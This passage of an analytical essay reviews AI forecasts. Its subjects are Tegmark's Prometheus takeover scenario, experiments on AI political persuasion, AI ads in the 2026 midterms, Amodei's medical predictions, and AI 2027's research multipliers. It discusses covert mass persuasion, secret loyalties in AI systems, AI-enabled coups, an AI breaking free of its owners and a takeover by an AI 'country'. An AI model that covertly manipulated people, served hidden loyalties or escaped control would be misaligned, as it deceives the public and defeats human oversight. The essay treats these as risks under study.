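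The team also considers selling computer games, and expects to turn $1 million of computing into $250 million of sales in eight days, which is about eight doublings, or 3 percent an hour. Tegmark calls this rate "much more sustainable", but it couldn't last long either, because another eight days would require more than $60 billion in sales, about half of what the world then spent on games in a year. The Omegas reject the plan on security grounds.

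Entertainment revenue grows from $10 million to $100 million a day in two months. That means doubling about every 18 days, some fifty times slower than on Mechanical Turk, although Prometheus is much more capable by then. The audience now limits growth, because Prometheus can make an episode quickly but people still have to hear about the series, find time for it and decide to pay. At 49 cents an episode, $100 million a day means about 200 million paid episodes, or 150 million hours of viewing.

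### New technology in other people's hands

Prometheus also invents things, which people build. The Omegas hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them reports written by Prometheus, telling each site that the reports come from another. The engineers test the new techniques, learn them and use their machines to build better machines. Within two years they are making better computer hardware than any made before, which the Omegas keep for Prometheus.

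The team sells other inventions, including batteries, solar panels, superconducting wire and robots, through companies that seem unconnected. Over the years, the robots replace most workers in manufacturing, transport and farming. The companies spend much of their profit on community projects, which often employ the people who lost those jobs.

This scenario is slower and more believable than Yudkowsky's week, because the pace depends on how fast people can learn and build. But Tegmark still skips most of the trial and error that he says takes human researchers years, because Prometheus "already had the next steps figured out". He doesn't explain how it could know those steps before anyone had done the experiments.

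Some details of the story also run into practical limits. The new battery holds twice as much energy as an ordinary laptop battery and charges in under a minute. If an ordinary battery holds 50 watt-hours, the new one would need a charger of at least 6 kilowatts, about twice what a British wall socket can supply. A review of the book in New Left Review complains that Tegmark dismisses the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and accepts only the limits of physics. The same complaint applies to much of what his superintelligence builds.

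### From news channels to world government

Within a year of starting Prometheus, the Omegas launch news channels that are free, carry no advertising and lose money on purpose. They hire excellent reporters and cover local corruption that other outlets can't afford to investigate. In a divided country, they run a channel for each side and make the channels appear to have different owners. Until about two years after the launch of Prometheus, the Omegas' main aim for the channels is to win trust.

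The Omegas then start using their channels to persuade people, toning down old conflicts and warning about nuclear war. Free online courses lead people through videos that each shift their views a little and make them want to watch the next. Support grows for a programme with seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Most of these weaken national governments, and the last gives the governments' work to companies that the Omegas own. The right likes the tax cuts and the left likes the military cuts, so neither side organises much resistance.

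Parties with this programme run candidates whom Prometheus has chosen and win landslides in one country after another. The Humanitarian Alliance provides better schools and services than governments do, and its budget grows to far exceed those of all governments combined. Coups and uprisings remove the few dictators who refuse to be bought. The Alliance eventually becomes a world government, though hardly anyone knows who runs it.

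Tegmark explains the voters' gratitude by noting that the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4 percent of the world's income, so a modest share of the Omegas' profits could win them over. But doubling those incomes would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. At $100 million a day, the entertainment company takes in $36.5 billion a year, about 1 percent of that. The Omegas would have to own a large part of the world economy before they could afford this. They would also have to wait for elections, which most countries hold every four or five years. Tegmark gives few dates after the second year, and the rest of the plan could easily take a decade.

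### A takeover by people

Prometheus has something like Bostrom's social manipulation superpower, but uses it for its owners. The owners gain a familiar kind of political power. People believe their news, vote for their candidates and depend on their services, and most voters think life is getting better. Even someone who suspects the takeover would therefore find it hard to oppose.

The secrecy is less convincing. Thousands of employees, a web of shell companies and a series of giant data centres must go unexposed for years, even though people start speculating within months that the company has a powerful AI. No rival builds anything similar in that time, which is as doubtful here as in the Sable story. A competitor with its own Prometheus could trace the ownership of the news channels or start better ones.

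*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize power with much less public goodwill than the Omegas have. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI could remove this check if a head of government replaced soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking, weapons design and persuasion, which is roughly what the Omegas do.

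The paper recommends making rules against such uses, auditing AI for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the best systems. Governments could also buy AI from more than one supplier. These measures might work against a known company or an ambitious president, but would do little about the Omegas unless somebody found out that Prometheus existed.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the problems that rapid AI progress could bring, lists "human takeover" as a danger separate from takeover by AI. But the first may lead to the second. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people who seized power this way would be very easy for a disloyal AI to overthrow, since they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. Tegmark seems to agree, since according to New Left Review he insists that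 Prometheus would sooner or later break free.

### What one conversation can do

The Omegas' plan depends on changing the minds of a large part of humanity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that tested how well AI persuades people, using 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

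The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. Chatting with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing in training added about 1.6 points, so if the trend continued, even a million times as much would add less than ten. Later training mattered more, and two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also made a small open model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick its most promising reply at each turn. This would make it harder for a group like the Omegas to keep the monopoly on persuasion it wants.

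Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point, so these experiments give little support to the idea that courses and videos could persuade people by being fitted to each viewer. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that neither tailoring nor interaction was much more persuasive than one generic message. In the much larger British experiments, tailoring also made little difference, but interaction was much more persuasive than a generic message.

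The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. They then moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. But they were also less accurate with this instruction. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had started out opposed, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

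Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders and found that AI was more persuasive than every group. Participants chatted by text about British policy without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

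| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it.

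The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In Vinge's terms this is weak superhumanity, since the AI made many more points than a person could, but not better ones. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

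In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign that relied on such conversations would have to hold them shortly before the vote or keep repeating them, and nobody yet knows how well repetition works.

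### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

People in these experiments were paid to have a political conversation, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot covertly brings up politics during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it normally for four weeks.

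For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. The researchers had chosen a topic on which they expected people to be fairly easy to move. (In Tegmark's story, the basic income movement collapses because the Omegas' community projects make it unnecessary.)

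Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question measure, the covert effect was barely detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The 21 points measure how many people changed sides, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0-to-100 ratings in the British experiments. The open conversation moved the average answer by 0.49 on Velez and colleagues' five-point scale, or about 12 percent of the scale's range, which is close to the 12.9 points in the British study.

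The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot brought it up, it usually spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave it more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would presumably be easier to catch.

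The Omegas have some advantages over this chatbot. They own the news, the entertainment and the courses, so people come to them for the message, and they have years instead of eight weeks. Their secrecy is also different, because a documentary about nuclear war makes its case openly and only its owner is secret. The experiment is therefore a better test of a company that quietly alters its chatbot than of a media empire. But it does show that a brief mention achieves little, and many of the Omegas' early methods are no stronger.

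### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the November 2026 US midterm elections used AI mostly to make advertisements. They spent $187 million promoting these ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads. The multiple is so large mainly because the implied 2024 total was only about $60,000.

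These ads were still a small part of the campaign. Researchers at Wesleyan University had found 164 of them by 4 September, backed by just under $80 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Spending on all political ads had already reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*. The AI ads found therefore accounted for less than 3 percent of spending, though the researchers stressed that they were missing some.

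Their number had risen to 220 by October (Greenwood 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Some showed events that never happened. PolitiFact describes ads of this kind by a group called Citizens for Sanity, which used a lifelike imitation of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas.

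None of these figures shows how many votes the ads changed. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their impact was yet to be seen and that no federal rules covered them. The money may also have gone to a weaker form of persuasion. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that conversations with leading AI models persuaded people more than standard campaign ads did.

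In April, a Republican operative expected AI agents to phone voters and try to win them over, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Republican strategists were already using AI to simulate how voters would react to events, while most Democratic operatives were slower to adopt it.

### Winning elections and governing

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a voter has to receive a message as well as accept it. A campaign's total effect is therefore roughly the share of voters it reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them.

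If 5 percent of voters had an open conversation with a campaign's AI, and it worked as well as the one about basic income, overall support would rise by about 1 percentage point. Opinions about candidates are probably harder to change. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. If that meant a shift of four percentage points in how those people voted, reaching 5 percent of voters would change the result by only 0.2 points.

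Either effect could decide a very close election, but the Omegas win landslides. A campaign would need a net gain of ten points to turn an even split into 60 to 40. Even at 21 points per conversation, its AI would have to talk to almost half of all voters shortly before the vote, with no opposing AI talking to them. If both sides had equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the AI could then gain power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

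The AI in these experiments won by producing more claims, but a qualitatively better mind like Prometheus might find a more effective method that nobody has tried. It would still need people's attention, which the Omegas get by making the most popular entertainment in the world, and this entertainment matters more to their success than any persuasive trick.

After winning an election, the Omegas would also have to govern. Persuasion that fades within a year has to be renewed before every vote, while good schools and clinics give people a lasting reason to be loyal. The Alliance's power rests largely on such services, so it depends on whether AI can create the wealth to pay for them and run them well. Persuasion experiments don't test this. Amodei hopes that AI will strengthen democracy by making public services better and fairer. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a leader who had won only one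 election could replace officials and soldiers with loyal machines, and would then have much less need to persuade anyone.

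## Amodei: a century of medicine in ten years

Better medicine is one of the oldest predictions in writing on the singularity. In 1962, Good expected it to advance by giant strides every month. Ray Kurzweil has since said that people alive today need not die of old age, and has named the year when he expects this to become true. Amodei claims less and argues for it in more detail. He thinks AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

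### Kurzweil and longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "escape velocity", the point at which it adds to people's remaining life expectancy as fast as they use it up. Speaking at the South by Southwest festival in 2024, he predicted this for 2029, at least for people who look after themselves. If progress adds g years to someone's remaining life expectancy in the course of a year, then roughly

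years left next year = years left now − 1 + g

Escape velocity means that g has reached 1. Above 1, in Kurzweil's view, people in effect grow younger.

Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so g averaged about 0.35. It was lower for older people, because much of the gain came from saving children. Progress would have to become about three times as fast and work mainly on the old. It would also have to continue, because a 90-year-old with five years left who gains exactly one year every year will still have only five years left when progress stops.

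Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. Adam Becker notes that this doesn't seem to have happened, in a critical chapter of *More Everything Forever* (2025) that has the same title as Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Becker also credits Kurzweil with some good forecasts, such as computer victory at chess by 2000 and the spread of military drones by 2009. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own accuracy at 86 percent, though some independent estimates are much lower.

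Both of those successes concerned machines. Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Computer chips did improve this way for decades, but drug research has become less productive, as Thorstad's figures show. The 2029 date has not passed yet, but a trend in chips is weak evidence for it.

### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes a machine and then asks what would limit it. This "powerful AI", as he calls it, would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, use a computer as a remote employee does, order materials and direct experiments. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could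 work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

A million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Most of the advantage comes from the number of copies. Even at 100 times human speed, a subjective year takes three and a half days, compared with about half a minute for Vinge's fast mind.

Amodei has an interest in high expectations for AI because his company, Anthropic, sells it. He concedes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits. But he has done research in biology and neuroscience, and he explains his reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it.

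Amodei rejects two extreme views of what the geniuses could do. The first is that they would transform the world in seconds or days. He replies that building hardware and doing experiments would soon slow them down, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that they would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit the rate of progress. He finds this equally implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

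### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position between them. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots hardly help once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking similar questions about intelligence. One is about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a task yields when a smarter mind does it. The other is what runs short when intelligence is plentiful, and he names five such things.

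| Limit | Amodei's example | What AI might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Develop laboratory tests that replace work on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Speed up the building of a larger accelerator |
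| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Little, in the general case |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Help to improve the system of clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Extra intelligence sometimes helps little, as in predicting chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

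Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, AI would find ways around many of them, though never the laws of physics. He also thinks that powerful AI will probably design still more powerful AI, as Good predicted, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the same limits will slow progress.

### Ten times as many discoveries

His estimate for biology has three steps:

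1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
2. Powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often.
3. Nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from them, so five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

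The second step is the boldest, and Amodei supports it with history. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the projects had little money. Scientists could often have made the discovery much earlier. For example, they had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

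These are real reasons, but the evidence for each has another possible explanation. Someone who makes one great discovery gets money, equipment and the best students for the next, so repeated success isn't only a matter of talent. The CRISPR delay was partly due to a shortage of data. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but they didn't connect them with immunity until 2005, when they had sequenced enough viruses to recognise viral DNA between the repeats. A genius in 1990 could not have made that comparison. Gene editing took only about seven more years, and cleverer people might have got there sooner.

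The third step matters less than it seems. Suppose that major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace. Progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, so ten years would still bring 55 years' worth, though five years would bring only about 27.

A larger difficulty is the delay between a discovery and a treatment. Scientists turned CRISPR into a tool for cutting DNA at chosen sites in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. With a delay like that, even a discovery made on the first day of Amodei's decade would reach patients after the decade ended. His forecast of cures therefore depends on shortening this delay as well as on making more discoveries.

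### Why not a century in one year

Although Amodei thinks the geniuses could speed biology up tenfold, he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of expensive laboratories. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average.

The two opinions are compatible because more copies allow more projects to run at once but don't shorten the wait between successive steps in each project. Suppose each round of an animal experiment takes three months and researchers need its result to plan the next. A project could then complete at most four rounds in one year and forty in ten. More copies could run a thousand such projects at once, but each would still be limited to four rounds in the first year. A cure that needs twenty successive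 rounds would take five years, regardless of how many teams were looking for it.

### What the decade would bring

Amodei says that his list of results has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly be wrong in the details. He expects:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease
- reductions of 95 percent or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and of most genetic disease, with cures for many people who already have a genetic disease
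- cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction
- control over one's own weight, appearance and reproduction
- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

For several of these, Amodei extends a trend, assuming that AI will do in a decade what people would do in a century. Cancer is the easiest to check. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year, which he takes to mean that we are on course to eliminate most cancer this century. A hundred years at that rate would cut the death rate by 87 percent, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. Reaching the 95 percent he gives would take 148 years. So the trend supports "most cancer" but not quite his number, and it doesn't measure how many people get cancer.

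The trend behind the 150-year lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so Amodei calls another doubling "on trend", though he admits that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing early deaths. The longest verified human life lasted 122 years. He also points out that some turtles live for 200 years and that drugs have increased the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. The same gain would raise a life expectancy of 75 to between 94 and 113.

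Amodei notes that nobody could confirm within ten years that people now live to 150. Researchers would need biomarkers, measurable signs of ageing that respond quickly to treatment. They would also need to know that a drug which improves a biomarker slows ageing itself, and for the first such drugs they could learn this only by waiting. If all this succeeds, Amodei thinks medicine might reach escape velocity, though there is no guarantee that biology allows it. His hope is close to Kurzweil's, but he does not adopt Kurzweil's date of 2029.

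### How long one drug takes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes rough durations for the three phases of human trials, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) collects. With these durations, the waiting formula can be applied to a single drug. The FDA's list doesn't cover laboratory work or the agency's own review, so the calculation below assumes four years of laboratory work, half of it spent waiting, and one year of review.

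| Stage | FDA's range | Assumed length | Of which waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | none given | 4 years | 2 years |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | several months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Phase 2: first signs that it works, in up to several hundred patients | several months to 2 years | 18 months | 18 months |
| Phase 3: comparison with the alternative, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 3 years | 3 years |
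| Review | none given | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total | | 10 years | 8 years |

Eight years out of ten are waiting, so s is 0.8. For a mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, the formula gives

1/(0.8 + 0.2/100) ≈ 1.25

The drug would arrive after eight years and one week. An infinitely fast mind would save only the week.

Amodei argues that the waiting can shrink too. He blames bureaucracy for some of it, but thinks trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge trial to tell such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei suggests that a drug that works really well could take about a year from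 start to finish. If trials and review together took one year, the drug in the table would arrive after about three years instead of eight, with nearly all of the time saved coming from less waiting rather than faster thought.

But the vaccines are a favourable case. COVID was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew the results. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease could work perfectly and still need years of testing, because healthy people take years to become ill. Amodei hopes for laboratory models or simulations that predict what a drug will do in humans. Developers would first have to check those predictions against slow human trials.

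Intelligence can also help by choosing better drugs to test. According to the FDA, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent pass Phase 3. If each figure is a share of the drugs that entered that phase, only six or seven in a hundred pass all three. An AI that could identify those drugs in advance would produce about fifteen times as many successes from the same number of tested drugs, even if no trial became shorter. Amodei's argument depends on gains of this kind, which are more plausible than a cure in a week.

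### Better diagnosis

The most impressive medical results of 2026 are in diagnosis, which depends more on reasoning and less on waiting. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose explanations, debate them and decide what to do next. According to a Reuters report published by KSL as *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO begins with little information, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its opinion as results come in. Older systems usually receive all the facts at once.

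Microsoft's researchers tested the company's AI diagnostic system on 304 very difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases, in a study published in *Science* on 22 October. EconoTimes reports the results in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, physicians using textbooks and the internet | 83% | 36% |
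| Difficult cases, physicians without them | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A cheaper version still diagnosed 81 percent of the difficult cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of comparable systems.

The physicians were generalists working alone. TechCrunch objected that in a hospital, specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard (reported in 박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the AI was also far ahead. The patients were simulated, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone would have recovered sooner. Microsoft plans further research with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

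The company announced the results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Under Bostrom's definition, a system that only diagnoses is not a superintelligence, and neither is a chess program. Better diagnosis is also not the main kind of progress that Amodei forecasts. A correct diagnosis helps a patient if a treatment exists and delaying it would do harm, so a more accurate diagnosis does little for someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease.

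Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence from real patients. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, published in *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, without an increase in false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44 percent cut in the time radiologists spent reading scans, or at least in the number of readings they had to do.

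The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. They found 12 percent fewer with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI can examine a scan in moments, but the researchers could count these cancers only after the interval had passed. They would need even more time to learn whether the women live longer.

### New drugs

AI has made less progress on cures. As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Some earlier candidates had failed, including one in Phase 1 and another partway through Phase 2.

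People disagree about how much AI must contribute for a drug to count as "AI-discovered". AI may identify the drug's target in the body, design the molecule or predict how it will behave. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

A clearer case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received it in what the company calls the first Phase III trial of a generative AI-driven drug. If the trial takes one to four years, the usual length of Phase III according to the FDA, it will end between late 2027 and late 2030, and regulatory review will follow.

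None of this refutes Amodei, because his five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists. He thought that could happen as early as 2026, and companies developed both drugs with much weaker tools. By December 2026, AI met his requirement of proving unsolved theorems. It is harder to judge whether it was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and it was not yet running most of the world's biology laboratories. The two drugs do show that human trials have so far taken as long as before. If powerful AI arrives soon, many more good candidates should enter Phase 1 well before there are many more cures.

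### Wealth, peace and democracy

Amodei is less confident that AI can distribute the benefits of what it invents. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and laboratory research can't solve corruption or weak institutions. He still expects AI to help, because good decisions have made some countries rich and eliminated some diseases.

Amodei does not predict progress in politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy, because both sides of a conflict can use it and it could give dictators the propaganda and surveillance they want. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer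 a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its rivals would do better to accept the offer than to compete. Amodei calls the result he hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Such a lead would come close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, except that governments would hold it instead of a machine. The plan assumes that the democracies can get far enough ahead and that they will remain democracies afterwards. *AI-enabled coups* gives reasons to doubt the second assumption. The plan also suits Amodei's interests as the head of an American AI company, because it requires democracies to build AI quickly.

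Within countries, Amodei hopes that AI could help dissidents as well as rulers. He imagines everyone carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. AI might also help people claim the public services they are entitled to and help courts apply vague standards more consistently, though he doesn't want it to replace judges. He calls these ideas vague and possibly utopian, and is much more confident about his medical predictions.

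### The same country as a threat

In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and asked what could go wrong. He invites readers to imagine that they are a national security adviser and that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027. Each of its people is far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and the country takes ten mental steps for every one of ours. The adviser should worry about five things:

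- The country may have hostile goals of its own.
- It may obey anyone, including terrorists who want help with mass destruction.
- A dictator or a company may control it and use it to seize power.
- It may trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
- It may change the world so fast that the side effects are destabilising.

Amodei thinks such a country would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. Its lack of bodies would not protect us much, because it could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or have robots built.

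The main question is whether it would choose to, and here Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect a sufficiently capable AI to seek power almost whatever its goals are, because power helps with nearly everything. Amodei calls this a vague argument that people mistake for proof. In his experience, models don't pursue one narrow goal. They pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text, and later training selects among these. But he still worries that a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everybody else. He considers such a disaster a real risk, but he doesn't think theory alone shows that it is inevitable or even probable.

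He believes that people can overcome the dangers if they act carefully, and that the odds are good. Fortune (2026) called the essay as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, but did not accuse him of insincerity. It pointed to his repeated mentions of the "constitution", the written principles that Anthropic uses to shape Claude and that set the company apart from competitors. The warning partly serves his commercial interest and partly works against it, so his motives are a poor guide to whether it is correct.

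The two essays describe the same abilities, but the five limits restrain harmful uses less than helpful ones. A dangerous AI would still have to wait for cells to grow, and could not break the laws of physics. But an AI working to cure people must also respect the law, obtain patients' consent and prove over several years that its drug is safe. These steps make up most of the waiting in the ten-year drug timeline, and an AI that acted regardless of whom it harmed could skip them.

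## AI 2027 and Forethought: automated research and a robot economy

Amodei's geniuses would spend much of their decade waiting for experiments on cells, animals and patients. AI research involves less waiting because most of its experiments run on computers, and a company that automated it could use each advance to build a better researcher. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its research this way. The co-authors include Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team intended the scenario as a forecast and prepared for it with about 25 tabletop exercises.

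### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

AI 2027 describes each AI system by its "progress multiplier". If the multiplier is 3, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier includes the time experiments take, but it covers only better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
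|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code very well under supervision, but is bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better and much faster than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human | 50 |
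| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Each copy's lead over the best human AI researcher is twice that researcher's lead over a typical OpenBrain scientist | none given |

In the faster of AI 2027's two branches, AI is much better than the best human at every kind of intellectual work by December 2027. Six months later, the copies of the AI Agent-5 have lived through a century of subjective time.

The story includes bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times faster, because the company still has to choose experiments and wait for them to run. Computing power also keeps growing at its old pace. The authors attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to computing power and half to algorithms, so making algorithmic progress 10 times as fast makes overall progress about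 5.5 times as fast.

### Where the multipliers come from

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers for 2027. For each step, they estimate how long people alone would need, without more computing power for training, and how much AI would speed up the work. They then combine the two estimates in a simulation.

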